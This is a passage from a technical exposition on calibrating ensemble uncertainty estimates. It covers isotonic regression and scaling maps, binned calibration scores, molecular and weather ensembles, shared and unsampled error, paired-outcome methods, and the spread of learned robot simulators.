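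4. The last value, 9, is larger than 3, so keep it.

The fitted variances are 1, 3, 3 and 9. Among all sequences that never decrease, this one minimises both the sum of squared differences from the squared errors and the Gaussian NLL. The choice between least squares and likelihood, which matters when fitting a line, therefore makes no difference here.

The two ends of the map are fragile because each can depend on a single error, as the values 1 and 9 do in the example. If the case with the smallest spread had an error of zero, the map would predict a variance of zero for new cases like it. With more data, the pools in the middle of the map are usually large, but the first and last pools can still be very small.

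The invented 12-pair example shows how much the maps differ for a rare spread.

| Map | Variance at S² = 1.25 | Variance at S² = 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, three bins | 1.90 | 3.75 |
| Line through the bins | 1.76 | 8.2 |
| One factor | 1.83 | 8.8 |
| One factor per bin | 1.92 | 9.1 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.93 | 4.9 |

All five maps roughly agree in the middle of the data. At a spread of 6.0, beyond the calibration data's maximum of 4.1, the predictions depend mainly on the form of the map. Isotonic regression usually extends its last value, as the lookup table does, while the other three maps keep rising.

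Busk and colleagues applied isotonic regression to QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small organic molecules with calculated energies. Each network also predicted the variance of its own error, so the total predicted variance was the average of these variances plus the spread among the networks' predictions. This total was about three times too large. It cannot be smaller than the average of the networks' variances, even though averaging the five networks' predictions lowers the error. Adjusting only the total does not identify which part is wrong, so some methods multiply each part by its own factor. The group later applied the same approach to forces as well as energies in *Graph Neural Network Interatomic Potential Ensembles with Calibrated Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2023).

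The right correction depends heavily on where the ensemble will be used. When Busk and colleagues trained and tested on QM9, the recalibration map multiplied the variance by 0.30 on average. They also tested QM9-trained networks on PC9, a more diverse collection whose energies came from a slightly different calculation. For that test they fitted the map on molecules that appear in both collections, and the average factor was 135. Using the QM9 map on PC9 would have made the predicted variances hundreds of times too small.

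### Noise in binned calibration scores

Researchers often compare these maps using the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE), which Levi and colleagues introduced. They sort the test cases by predicted variance and divide them into B equal bins. For each bin, they calculate the difference between the root-mean-square error and the root of the mean predicted variance, then divide it by the latter. The ENCE is the average absolute value of these relative differences.

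Pernot showed that the score of a perfectly calibrated set is not zero and grows with the square root of the number of bins. Each bin's root-mean-square error differs from its true value by chance, and the absolute value prevents positive and negative differences from cancelling. For N Gaussian errors, the expected score is about

ENCE ≈ √(B/(πN)).

With 5,000 cases and 36 bins, the score of a well-calibrated model is about 5%. With nine bins it is 2.4%. A researcher can therefore halve the score by using a quarter as many bins. Scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same bins and equally large test sets.

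The noise matters much less for a badly calibrated model, because most of the differences have the same sign. A fall from 30% to 5% is therefore real evidence that a map has helped, but the remaining 5% may be mostly noise.

Pernot corrects the ENCE by computing it for several numbers of bins, B, plotting it against √B and extending a straight line back to zero bins. The intercept should be close to zero if the predictions are well calibrated. Busk and colleagues had reported an ENCE of about 5% for the recalibrated QM9 energies. Pernot found an intercept of 1.9%, with an uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points, so more than half of the reported score was noise.

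Isotonic regression causes another problem for binned scores. It gives many cases the same predicted variance, and a bin boundary can split a group of these tied cases. Their order in the data file then determines which errors go into which bin. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023), also by Pernot, examines how this affects calibration scores.

### Bins against isotonic regression

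Pernot compared bin-wise scaling with isotonic regression on the QM9 predictions from Busk and colleagues, using 10,000 molecules for calibration and 13,885 for testing. Before correction, the squared error divided by the predicted variance averaged 0.31 in the calibration set and 0.32 in the test set. This ratio rose with the predicted variance, so a single scaling factor could not make the predictions consistent across the range of variances.

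Pernot divided the test molecules into 100 groups, calculated the mean of e²/v in each, and averaged the absolute values of the logarithms of these means. The resulting score measures consistency when the molecules are grouped by predicted variance, and adaptivity when they are grouped by molecular mass or by the share of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen. Lower scores are better, but with about 139 molecules per group, even perfectly calibrated variances give a score of about 0.1.

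| Correction | Consistency | Adaptivity: mass | Adaptivity: composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 20 bins by predicted variance | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 40 bins by predicted variance | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 80 bins by predicted variance | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 80 bins by mass | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20 × 20 bins by both | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
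| Perfect predictions (simulated) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Pernot tried every number of bins from 2 to 99. Consistency was best with 20 to 40 bins, in some cases slightly better than with isotonic regression. Matching isotonic regression on adaptivity took at least 50 bins and sometimes 80, so no number of bins achieved both. However, the scores for these bin numbers differ very little, and Pernot notes that most of the scores are noisy. More importantly, every map based on predicted variance scored about 0.3 for mass, roughly three times the score of perfect predictions.

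More bins could not solve this problem, because predicted variance and mass were almost unrelated in these data. Changing the factor for one range of predicted variance therefore affected molecules of all masses in much the same way.

Binning by mass addressed adaptivity directly but did not carry over to new molecules. With 80 bins, the score for mass was 0.14 on the calibration set and 0.40 on the test set. The two-way grid had the best adaptivity scores on the test set, but it needed 400 factors, each based on only 25 molecules. By the √(2/N) rule, each factor has a relative error of at least 28%. Average calibration on the test set was also off by about 17% with the grid, compared with 3% with isotonic regression. Grouping the molecules by their numbers of oxygen and nitrogen atoms also helped little.

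The test used one dataset and one type of network, so the best number of bins may differ for others. Pernot concluded that simple corrections after training are unlikely to achieve both consistency and adaptivity, and suggested improving the uncertainties during training instead.

### Molecular models in 2026

A shallow ensemble, a design Kellner and Ceriotti proposed in 2024, does connect the spread to the error during training. Its members share every layer except the last, and the engineer trains them together by minimising the negative log-likelihood, using their spread as the predicted variance. On the ten standard datasets, a version with 64 members mostly did better than a constant variance.

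Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble*, tested the approach on five materials and molecules, including water, carbon and an ionic liquid (a salt that is liquid at moderate temperatures). They still applied one factor after training, but the correction was usually small. For networks trained on the likelihood of both energies and forces, the factor for the standard deviation was between 0.9 and 1.2 in nine of ten cases and 0.6 in the other, the energy of the ionic liquid.

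When the training likelihood covered only energies, a single factor often failed for forces. For the ionic liquid, a factor fitted to energies gave a force score of −598, on a scale where a constant variance scores 0. A separate factor for forces raised the score only to −42. The networks were overconfident about the forces on boron and fluorine atoms but described the rest of the liquid well, so no single factor could be right for both. This is an adaptivity failure like the one Pernot found for mass. Including the forces in the likelihood during training fixed it, raising the score to 60.

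With 32 members, the extra training made each pass through the ionic-liquid data 3 to 17 times slower than for a single network, depending on the design. Schäfer and colleagues first trained on the likelihood of the energies, then briefly retrained the whole network on both. This gave similar results and cut training time by up to 96%.

In their first attempt with the ionic liquid, the calibration structures came from a different distribution than the test structures, so the fitted factor made the predicted variances systematically too large. The researchers reshuffled the data to remove the difference, but a user who applies a model to new materials cannot do this.

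Separately trained ensembles and the single factor both remain in use. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (2025) uses the average of e²/S² without the small-ensemble correction.

In *Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning*, Garain, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026) tested recalibration on eight networks trained on 45,000 shapes of acrolein, a small molecule that can twist between two forms. The training shapes were all close to one form, and the networks then predicted the forces on shapes between the two. The predicted standard deviations were about five times too large, and the best single factor to multiply them by was 0.208. Isotonic regression reduced the average gap between stated and observed coverage from 0.37 to 0.01.

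The group wanted to skip the quantum-mechanical calculation wherever the networks were reliable. They trusted a prediction if twice its standard deviation was below 10 kcal/mol/Å. Before recalibration, only 3 shapes met this criterion. After isotonic regression, 4,546 did, and 61 of these had errors above the limit. Recalibrating with a single scaling factor did almost as well, with 4,518 shapes meeting the criterion and 60 of these having errors above the limit.

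They then retrained the networks without the 4,546 trusted shapes, using 5,499 new shapes instead of 10,045. On a separate set of unfamiliar shapes, the typical energy error was 0.23 kcal/mol, compared with 0.26 when they used all the new shapes. Recalibration therefore let them leave out 45% of the new training data without losing accuracy, although the test covered only one molecule and one round of retraining.

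An ensemble can have good average coverage and still identify few predictions as having low uncertainty. In a test on QM9, Garain and colleagues compared an ensemble of eight networks with evidential regression, in which a single network predicts a distribution over possible means and variances. After isotonic regression, both methods had coverage errors of 0.01 or less. But when they selected molecules with a small predicted uncertainty, the ensemble identified 37 and the single network identified 3,307, of which only 86 had errors above the limit.

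## When the ensemble samples only part of the uncertainty

A forecaster can fit any of the maps in the previous sections without knowing where the errors come from. But the spread doesn't include errors from sources that no member varies, such as a noisy thermometer or a flaw in the model that every member uses. Whether a map can still give the right variance depends on how the variance from these sources changes across inputs.

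### Three parts of the error variance

In a weather ensemble with realistic starting conditions, the error variance of the ensemble mean has three parts:

V = (1 + 1/M)D + N + B.

D is the variance of the distribution from which the members are drawn, and the spread S² estimates it. N is the outcome noise, the random part of the outcome that no model could predict from the input. B is the mean square of the error that all members share. The formula assumes that the three sources are independent. N and B together make up the unsampled variance, U.

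The Heathrow forecast has five members and a spread of 1.25, which accounts for an error variance of 1.5. Suppose thermometer noise adds 0.25, and the forecast model runs one degree too warm on half of such days and one degree too cold on the other half, which adds 1. The error variance is now 2.75, more than twice the spread. Machine-learning researchers call the noise in the outcome aleatoric uncertainty. They call the rest of the uncertainty epistemic, because a better model or more data could reduce it.

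An initial-condition ensemble varies only the starting state, so its spread covers the error from not knowing that state exactly. It doesn't cover error from the model's flaws, because all members share them. A weather centre that also varies the model's equations between members moves part of B into D.

The spread of a bootstrap ensemble covers the error from a limited training sample. If a model predicts the average of 100 past outcomes whose noise variance is 1, the variance across its bootstrap members is about 0.01, the sampling variance of that average. The error variance for a new outcome is 1.01, because the new outcome has its own noise. The members also share any error from a missing input or an unsuitable type of model.

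Neural networks that differ only in their random starting weights and data order all train on the same cases, so they share any error caused by an unrepresentative sample. Averaging many networks also removes most of the variation that their spread measures. The spread is then useful only if the networks disagree on the same inputs where they are wrong together.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, measured how much error such networks share. They trained eight image classifiers to predict what fraction of people would give each label to a small, sometimes ambiguous picture. Each picture had been labelled by more than 50 people, so outcome noise hardly affected the comparison. The variance among the eight networks, summed over the ten labels, was 0.014, but the squared error of their average was 0.053. The networks' individual deviations contribute only 0.014/8,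 or about 0.002, to the squared error of the average, so nearly all of the 0.053 was shared error.

Some designs make members share even more. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested five-member ensembles that predict the motion of a four-legged robot. The members had separate output layers but shared a trunk, the main body of the network, which held 89% of each member's parameters. For predictions one time step ahead, the mean squared error was 7.6 times what the spread implied, compared with 2.6 times for five completely separate networks. The test used only four recorded trajectories, and the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so the shared trunk may not explain the whole difference. The gap that remains with separate networks includes the effect of whatever separately trained networks still have in common.

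### What the intercept and slope absorb

If the unsampled variance U is the same for every input and the ensemble is large, the true error variance is U + S², so the line v = a + bS² is exactly right with a = U and b = 1. Kolczynski and colleagues simulated this case by adding observation noise only to the errors.

A forecaster cannot estimate the noise variance from the intercept alone, because a constant that appears only in the ensemble's variance lowers the intercept. Suppose the errors contain noise of variance 0.4 that the members lack, and the members contain useless variation of variance 0.4 that the errors lack. The two cancel, so the ideal intercept is zero and the ideal slope is 1. This map gives the correct variance even though the ensemble represents neither source correctly.

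If the unsampled variance rises in proportion to the spread, the slope absorbs the increase. Suppose that a model's flaws matter more on unsettled days, when the members also disagree more, so that U = 0.5 + 0.5S². The error variance is then 0.5 + 1.5S², and a line still fits it exactly. More generally, for a large ensemble the fitted slope is

b = 1 + Cov(U, S²)/Var(S²).

A slope of 1.5 could equally come from starting conditions that vary too little, with no change in U. The cause doesn't matter if you only need the error variance, but it does if you want to improve the forecast, because one cause requires a better model and the other requires larger perturbations.

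The bootstrap example is an extreme case of the same effect. Its spread is about N/100 and its error variance is 1.01N, so multiplying the spread by about 101 gives the right variance at any noise level. This works because noise in the old outcomes makes the members disagree, even though they do not sample the noise in the new outcome.

### Why one factor is not enough

A map without an intercept can only account for a constant unsampled variance by adding variance to each input in proportion to S². Suppose a large ensemble has S² = 0.5 on half of all days and S² = 4 on the other half, and the true error variance is 1 + S², so the correct variances are 1.5 and 5.

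A forecaster can choose a single factor that makes the average predicted variance, S², match the average squared error, e². These averages are 2.25 and 3.25, so the factor is 3.25/2.25 ≈ 1.44. The maximum likelihood factor is instead the average of e²/S², which is (3 + 1.25)/2 = 2.125.

| Map | Variance at S² = 0.5 | Variance at S² = 4 | Expected NLL above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.44 | 0.72 | 5.78 | 0.089 |
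| Factor of 2.125 | 1.06 | 8.5 | 0.046 |
| Constant of 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0.086 |
| Line, 1 + S² | 1.5 | 5 | 0 |

Both factors make the variance too small when the members agree and too large when they disagree. The factor of 1.44 gives a slightly worse NLL than a constant variance, even though the spread ranks the days perfectly. Fitting the factor by likelihood improves the variance on calm days, where a value that is much too small greatly increases the NLL, but makes it worse on the other days.

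Someone who checks only average coverage could easily miss the problem. With the likelihood factor, 70% of outcomes fall within one predicted standard deviation of the mean, close to the Gaussian 68%, but coverage is 60% on days with a small spread and 81% on days with a large one. Comparing the two factors shows the problem more clearly. With a large ensemble and a correct single-factor map, they would agree apart from sampling noise, but here one is 47% larger than the other.

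### When the unsampled variance is unrelated to the spread

An intercept can account only for the average unsampled variance. Suppose the unsampled variance U is 0.5 at coastal weather stations and 3.5 at mountain stations, and the ensemble has the same range of spreads at both. If half of the forecasts are for each type, the fitted line is v = 2 + S². At S² = 1, it predicts a variance of 3, which matches the average squared error at that spread. But the true variance is 1.5 at coastal stations and 4.5 at mountain stations, so the interval within one predicted standard deviation of the mean covers 84% of outcomes on the coast and 59% in the mountains.

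The map is therefore consistent but not adaptive. Fitting a separate intercept for each station type would solve the problem here, if the forecaster knew that the type mattered and had enough past errors for each.

A Gaussian forecast with the pooled variance also has tails that are too thin. In the example, 0.72% of outcomes lie more than three predicted standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian. Nearly all of these outcomes come from the mountain stations. A Student's t distribution could describe the pooled errors better, but it would still give both types of station the same predicted uncertainty.

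Singh found such heavy tails after rescaling the spread of a published robot model with one factor for each forecast length. About 68% of errors fell within one predicted standard deviation, as they should. Two standard deviations should have covered 95%, but covered only 84% for forecasts of 100 steps. This could happen if the error variance differs between cases with the same spread, although individual errors can also have heavy tails for other reasons.

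### When the unsampled variance changes after calibration

A recalibration map reflects the unsampled variance in the data used to fit it. Suppose a forecaster has correctly fitted v = 1 + S², and a weather station then gets a worse thermometer, which raises the noise variance from 1 to 3. At S² = 0.5 the map still gives 1.5, but the true variance is now 3.5, and coverage within one predicted standard deviation falls from 68% to 49%. The ensemble members do not depend on the new thermometer, so their spread does not change.

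Only new outcomes can reveal the change. With the two equally common spreads from the earlier example, the average of e²/v would rise from 1 to 1.87. For 25 independent Gaussian errors from a calibrated forecast, this average has a standard deviation of 0.28, so the rise would usually be detectable within a few weeks of daily forecasts. If outcomes arrive years later, or never, the forecaster doesn't get this early warning.

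Shared errors can also grow without changing the variance among ensemble members. Johnson and colleagues made their image task harder by adding more labels and scrambling the central pixels, then trained new ensembles on it. The squared error of the average prediction rose from 0.053 to 0.148, but the variance was 0.014 in both tasks. Multiplying that variance by 3.8, the factor fitted on the easier task, would again have given 0.053, about a third of the actual error on the harder task. AI systems that judge other systems' answers can share errors in the same way.

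### Separate factors for noise and spread

If noise varies between inputs, an engineer can estimate it with a separate model and use that estimate in place of a constant intercept. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, do this for prediction intervals. Their interval around a forecast f extends to

f ± (γ₁ × noise width + γ₂ × ensemble width),

where both widths depend on the input and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. For a 95% interval, the main version works as follows:

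1. Choose the type of model with the smallest error on validation data and train 100 copies on bootstrap samples. The median of the copies is the forecast, and the distances from the median to their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ensemble widths.
2. Calculate the errors of this forecast on the training data. Fit a quantile regression, which predicts chosen percentiles of the errors at each input, and use it to obtain the noise widths.
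3. For each of more than 4,000 values of the ratio γ₂/γ₁, find the smallest γ₁ for which the intervals contain 95% of the outcomes in the calibration set.
4. Keep the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, a proper score that penalises both wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them.

Fitting step 2 to errors instead of outcomes makes the method more stable. If the regression is too simple to learn any pattern in the errors, it gives a constant noise width, which is often acceptable. An equally simple regression on the outcomes would include predictable differences between inputs in its noise estimate.

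In a simulation with constant noise and a target coverage of 90%, intervals based only on noise covered too few outcomes where training data was sparse. Intervals based only on the ensemble covered slightly too few where data was plentiful and became far too wide where it was sparse. Intervals that combined both kept coverage near 90% throughout.

Azizi and colleagues then tested the method on 17 real datasets, with ten random splits of each. After all intervals were adjusted to the same coverage, the ensemble-only intervals were on average 17.5% wider than the combined ones, and intervals from quantile regression on the outcomes were 28.3% wider. Intervals that used only the noise widths from step 2 were just 3% wider. Most of the advantage over ordinary quantile regression therefore came from modelling the errors, and adding the ensemble narrowed the intervals only a little. The ensemble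 had a clearer effect on which inputs got wide intervals, as the noise-only intervals had a 9.4% higher quantile loss than the combined ones.

In a case study on house prices in Ames, Iowa, the balance between the ensemble and noise parts of the interval depended on the number of features and the amount of training data. With only two features of each house, the ensemble part was 3% as large as the noise part. With all 80 features, it was 7.7 times as large, and with all 80 features but only a fifth of the training houses, it was about 250 times as large. Azizi and colleagues take this to mean that the method finds the dominant source of uncertainty.

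The direction of these changes makes sense, but the ratios do not measure noise. Discarding four-fifths of the training houses cannot make sale prices less random, yet γ₁ fell from 0.13 to 0.01. The calibration step favors whichever estimate best predicts the total error, and bootstrap spread can serve as a proxy for noise, as in the example with the average of 100 outcomes. The noise widths can also include shared error, because the errors in step 2 contain both noise and shared error. Azizi and colleagues say that the ratio can be interpreted only if both estimates are right apart from their scale.

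Adding widths is also an approximation. The variances of independent errors add, so if both errors are Gaussian, a noise width of 3 and an ensemble width of 4 should give a total width of 5, not 7. The two factors can correct the average size of the total but not every combination of widths. All the calibration sets in the tests had at least 150 cases, and the two factors could overfit smaller sets.

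### When biases cancel

Shared errors can also mislead a forecaster who checks an ensemble by comparing its average spread with its average squared error. Dirkson and Buehner show that the two can match because several faults cancel. For members that are statistically interchangeable with one another,

E[(1 + 1/M) × mean S² − mean e²] = −(Δμ)² + Δσ² − 2ΔΣ.

Δμ is the long-run average of the members minus that of the truth. Δσ² is the long-run variance of a single member, over all the days in the record, minus that of the truth. ΔΣ is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. In a reliable ensemble all three are zero, but the sum can be zero even when the individual differences are not.

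The equation follows from two simpler ones. The expected spread is a member's long-run variance minus the covariance between members, because variation that all members share does not separate them. The expected squared error is the variance of the truth, plus the covariance between members, minus twice the covariance between a member and the truth, plus the squared bias and a small term for the limited number of members. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the three differences.

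The simplest cancellation is between an error in the mean and an error in the variance. Suppose a forecast is 0.3 degrees too cold, and a weather centre adds 0.09, the square of 0.3, to the variance of each member to make the spread match the error. The two errors cancel in that comparison, but the members are still too cold and now also vary too much.

A less obvious cancellation can occur without any average bias. In one of their simulations, with 50 members and 100,000 forecasts, the truth had a long-run variance of 1 and each member had a variance of 4. The covariance was 3.3 between members and 1.8 between a member and the truth. The expected spread is 4 − 3.3 = 0.7, and the expected squared error, apart from the small term for ensemble size, is 1 + 3.3 − 3.6 = 0.7. The rank histogram was also flat, so the ensemble passed both standard checks for reliability.

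The members in this simulation all exaggerate every departure from normal. When the ensemble mean is 2 degrees above normal, the truth is on average only 1.1 degrees above. Multiplying the mean's departure by 0.54 would reduce the squared error from 0.71 to about 0.02, so almost all of the error came from this shared, correctable exaggeration. The spread was more than 30 times too large for the corrected forecast. A forecaster who looked only at the averages would have corrected neither the exaggeration nor the spread.

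Dirkson and Buehner found the same kind of cancellation in Canada's 20-member operational global ensemble. They examined five-day temperature forecasts at roughly 800 metres above sea level, from mid-July to mid-September. Over much of the southeastern United States, the members varied considerably more over the two months than the analysed temperatures did, but the covariance term offset this excess. After they removed the average bias, the spread matched the error to within sampling noise and the rank histogram was nearly flat. The ensemble still predicted temperatures in the top 5% too often.

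Increasing the spread to match the error can make such an ensemble worse. In another of their examples, the members have twice the standard deviation of the truth, and the correlation is 0.9 both between members and between a member and the truth. For a large ensemble, the spread is 0.4 and the squared error is 1.0, so matching the error would mean multiplying the spread by 2.5. Halving every member's departure from normal instead makes the forecasts fully reliable. It reduces the spread to a quarter of its original value, 0.1, which equals the new squared error.

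Dirkson and Buehner therefore recommend checking three things separately at each location and forecast length: the average, the long-run variance, and whether the members correlate with each other as strongly as they do with the truth. To correct an unbiased ensemble, they rescale the ensemble mean by one factor and the members' distances from it by another, chosen so that the long-run variance matches the truth and the spread matches the remaining error. EMOS also corrects both the mean and the variance. A map from spread to error variance that doesn't correct the mean can still estimate the error variance of a poor forecast accurately, but that estimate counts correctable errors as unavoidable uncertainty.

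### What a second outcome would add

A second, independent outcome for the same input makes it possible to separate noise from the error of the ensemble mean. If the outcomes are y₁ and y₂, their differences from the ensemble mean, e₁ and e₂, share its error, but each has its own noise. The shared error cancels in y₁ − y₂, so (y₁ − y₂)²/2 equals the noise variance on average. The noise terms are independent and average to zero, so e₁e₂ equals the squared error of the ensemble mean on average.

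The two estimates always add up to the average squared error of the pair:

(e₁² + e₂²)/2 = e₁e₂ + (y₁ − y₂)²/2.

Suppose a model predicts 15 and two repetitions of an experiment give 17 and 16. The errors are 2 and 1. Their product, 2, estimates the squared error of the mean, and half the squared difference between the outcomes, 0.5, estimates the noise variance. The two estimates add up to 2.5, the average of the squared errors 4 and 1. If the outcomes had been 15.5 and 14.5, the product would have been −0.25. A squared error cannot be negative, so a single product is unreliable and the engineer must average over many inputs.

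With paired outcomes, an engineer can fit one map from spread to noise and another from spread to the squared error of the mean. If the ensemble's networks were trained separately on the same data, subtracting S²/M from the second map gives an estimate of the error they share.

The average product of the two errors in each pair is a noisy estimate of the model's error variance when the model is good. If all the errors are Gaussian and the model causes half of the total error variance, 200 pairs estimate the model's share with a relative standard error of 16%. If the model causes only a tenth, the relative standard error is 71%, and reducing it to 10% takes about 10,000 pairs. The noise variance has a relative standard error of 10% with 200 pairs in either case.

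What counts as noise depends on what the two outcomes share. With two thermometers at Heathrow, we could measure thermometer noise, but both would record the same weather, so the product would still include the error caused by chaos. If two doctors have learned the same mistaken rule for reading X-rays, their shared mistake also appears in the product, as though it were the model's error.

Johnson and colleagues use the product of two errors to scale the variance by a single factor. Their outcomes are 0 or 1, and the model supplies a probability p and an estimate v of its squared error. They average (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)/v over a calibration set, where y₁ and y₂ are two outcomes for the same input and v has a minimum value. The factor is the upper end of a confidence interval for this average. The rescaled variance gives an interval that contains the true probability for at least a chosen share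 of new inputs, without assumptions about the process that generated the data. Barber's impossibility result does not apply because it concerns inputs with a single outcome. If the rescaled variance is 0.01, the 90% interval extends 0.32 either side of p, about twice as far as a Gaussian interval would.

They also trained networks to predict both outcomes of a pair, using the first outcome to help predict the second. If a network's predicted probability is already correct, seeing the first outcome doesn't improve its prediction of the second. In the earlier X-ray example, suppose the network gives a 50% chance of needing a cast. If its prediction for a second doctor stays at 50% after the first says "yes", the scan is ambiguous. If the prediction rises to 90%, the original 50% reflected the network's failure to tell different kinds of scan apart. The implied variance of the true probability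 is then 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2.

On the image task, the better of two such networks predicted a squared error of 0.054, and the actual value was 0.052. On the harder version, it predicted 0.153 and the actual value was 0.150, while the ordinary ensemble's variance had stayed at 0.014. The pair method needed two labels per training image but only one network, and its predictions were as accurate as the ensemble's. Johnson and colleagues also describe an earlier approach by Lahlou and colleagues (2021), which trains a model to predict (y₁ − y₂)² and uses this estimate of the noise to work out the rest of the uncertainty.

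Foglia and colleagues extended pair prediction to numerical outcomes. They estimated the model's part of the variance as the covariance that the network predicts between the two outcomes. They also proved that copying a single outcome to make a pair does not work, because a network trained on such pairs learns that the outcomes are always equal. Its predicted covariance then becomes the total variance, including the noise.

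Many physical experiments already contain usable pairs of outcomes. Foglia and colleagues split long recordings of drone noise in two and treated the halves as separate outcomes. When they trained without two-bladed rotors, the predicted covariance was 139% higher on those rotors than on the training data. For three-bladed rotors, which lie between others in the training set, it was 49% higher. The networks' accuracy also fell more for two blades than for three. These results agree with the theory, but they did not compare the covariance with the actual squared error, and the theorems do not guarantee good estimates for inputs unlike the training data.

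Ahdritz and colleagues proved that k observed labels per input identify the first k moments of the true probabilities among inputs that a model treats alike. Two labels give the mean and variance, and further labels begin to show the shape of the distribution. The method works with an existing classifier by grouping inputs that receive the same prediction and estimating the distribution within each group. The amount of data required grows roughly as the number of possible labels raised to the power k.

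*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a calibration standard for models that predict a distribution of probabilities, and it needs only one outcome per input. Among all inputs given the same predicted distribution, the event must occur as often as the mean of that distribution implies. For example, if an ensemble's members all predict 70% for some inputs, and average 70% but disagree widely for others, the event must occur 70% of the time in both groups. The standard can therefore detect a mean that is accurate when the members agree but wrong when they disagree. However, multiplying every spread by the same factor while keeping the means fixed would not change the groups or their event rates, so the standard cannot show whether the spread is the right size.

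## Learned simulators and AI forecasters, 2018 to 2026

A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts the next state of a system, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, from the current state and the robot's next action. Engineers run the network on its own predictions for many steps, so they can train the robot's control program without using the robot. Many AI weather models also forecast in steps of a few hours. An ensemble of such networks gives a spread of predictions at every step, and a variance correction that works for the first step may fail badly for the hundredth.

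### Why many steps are harder

If each step adds an independent error with variance 1 and earlier errors carry forward unchanged, the error variance after 100 steps is 100, and the typical error is ten times as large as after one step. If the network instead makes the same error at every step, the typical error is 100 times as large. The ensemble spread may grow more slowly than the error, or not grow at all.

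Long forecasts also supply less calibration data than the number of errors suggests, because the errors within a trajectory are dependent. If a simulated robot stumbles at step 40, the errors at the following steps all come from that stumble. Singh, testing a simulator of a four-legged robot, cut ten 20-second recordings into 20 non-overlapping trajectories. Each had 368 forecast steps and 45 measured quantities, giving about 331,000 errors in total. By the √(2/N) rule, that many independent errors would determine a variance to within 0.25%, but 20 would determine it only to within 32%.

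Dependence can also make an uncertainty estimate look informative when it is not. In one of Singh's models, the predicted uncertainty correlated positively with the error for all 45 quantities. If the quantities were independent, this would happen by chance about 6 times in 100 trillion. But errors grow with the number of steps in every trajectory, so any estimate that also grows will correlate with them. When Singh paired each trajectory's predicted uncertainty with the errors of a different trajectory, an average of 43.8 of the 45 correlations were still positive.

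### Ranking errors and stating their size

An ensemble's spread can rank predictions correctly by risk and still give the wrong size for every error. The ranking is enough for an engineer deciding which predictions to check first, but stating an interval also requires the right error size.

In 2018, Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced PETS, which uses an ensemble of networks as a learned simulator. Each network also predicts the variance of its own error. Malik and colleagues (2019) recalibrated the uncertainty of a simulator used in reinforcement learning, where a control program learns from rewards. Lu and colleagues (2022) compared several uncertainty measures for simulators trained on recorded data, and reported both the rank correlation and the ordinary correlation with the true error. Rank correlation uses only the order of the values, while ordinary correlation also depends on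 the distances between them. Neither can show whether the spread is the right size, so Singh also measured coverage.

The size of the spread matters less when it is used only as a penalty. In MOPO, a method that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, the control program loses reward wherever the simulator's predictions are uncertain, so it learns to avoid those states. If the spread is too small by a constant factor, the engineer can increase the weight of the penalty to compensate, but no single weight works if the factor changes from step to step.

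### The robotic world model

In 2025, Li, Krause and Hutter published the Robotic World Model, a simulator of a four-legged robot. A follow-up added an ensemble of five members with a shared trunk and used the members' disagreement as a penalty. Singh tested the follow-up's released network on the 20 trajectories.

The spread ranked the errors well. Its rank correlation with the total absolute error was 0.90 over forecasts of up to 100 steps, the length used to train the control program. Summing the errors of 45 quantities raises the correlation, as regional averaging did for weather forecasts. The spread was also a better guide to the error than the number of steps. On 70 shorter segments, its ordinary correlation with the error was 0.68, compared with 0.40 for the size of the network's predicted change, which requires no extra computation.

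Part of this success came from telling difficult trajectories from easy ones. Over the full 368 steps, the ordinary correlation between the trajectories' average spreads and average errors was 0.88. It fell to 0.42 after Singh removed differences between trajectories and between steps. The spread is therefore less useful for finding when the simulator goes wrong within a trajectory.

The predicted spread was far too small. Within 100 steps, only 4.6% of errors were smaller than one predicted standard deviation, when 68% should have been. The average absolute error was 33 times the average spread, compared with 0.8 times for a calibrated Gaussian. Even one step ahead, only 16% of errors were within one standard deviation.

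### Why the spread was too small

Most of the loss of coverage over many steps came from how the released evaluation program combines the members. After each step, it averages the five predictions and starts every member's next step from that average. This discards their earlier disagreement, so the spread at step 100 reflects only the disagreement that arose in that step, while the error includes what accumulated over the earlier steps. On four of the trajectories, the error grew 13-fold between the first step and the full 368 steps, but the spread grew only 1.6-fold.

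Singh then let each member continue from its own predictions, so their paths could separate. Coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. The ratio between error and spread fell from 33 to about 2.4, which closed about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The program that trains the robot's controller follows one member in each simulated run, which Singh did not test.

The shared trunk also reduces the spread, because every member receives the same incomplete or distorted information from it. The table compares coverage at 100 steps for the released network and for Singh's ensembles with and without a shared trunk. Singh's ensembles were tested on four held-out trajectories.

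| Ensemble | Trajectories | Coverage when members restart from the average | Coverage when members continue separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released network | 20 | 4.6% | 33% |
| Five members with a shared trunk | 4 | 8.2% | 46% |
| Five separate networks | 4 | 15.3% | 60% |

When members restarted from the average, using separate networks halved the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps, from 10.5 to 5.2. The spread was larger by a factor of 1.65 and the errors were smaller by a factor of 1.23, so about 70% of the improvement came from the larger spread and the rest from better predictions. The 60% in the last row may be optimistic, since three separate networks reached only 48% in a test on 20 unseen trajectories.

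One step ahead, the released network's mean squared error was 174 times what the ensemble's spread implied, with a 95% interval from 82 to 255. Accumulation over successive steps cannot explain a shortfall in spread after a single step. Running the members separately does not remove unsampled variance, such as error from a model flaw that all members share.

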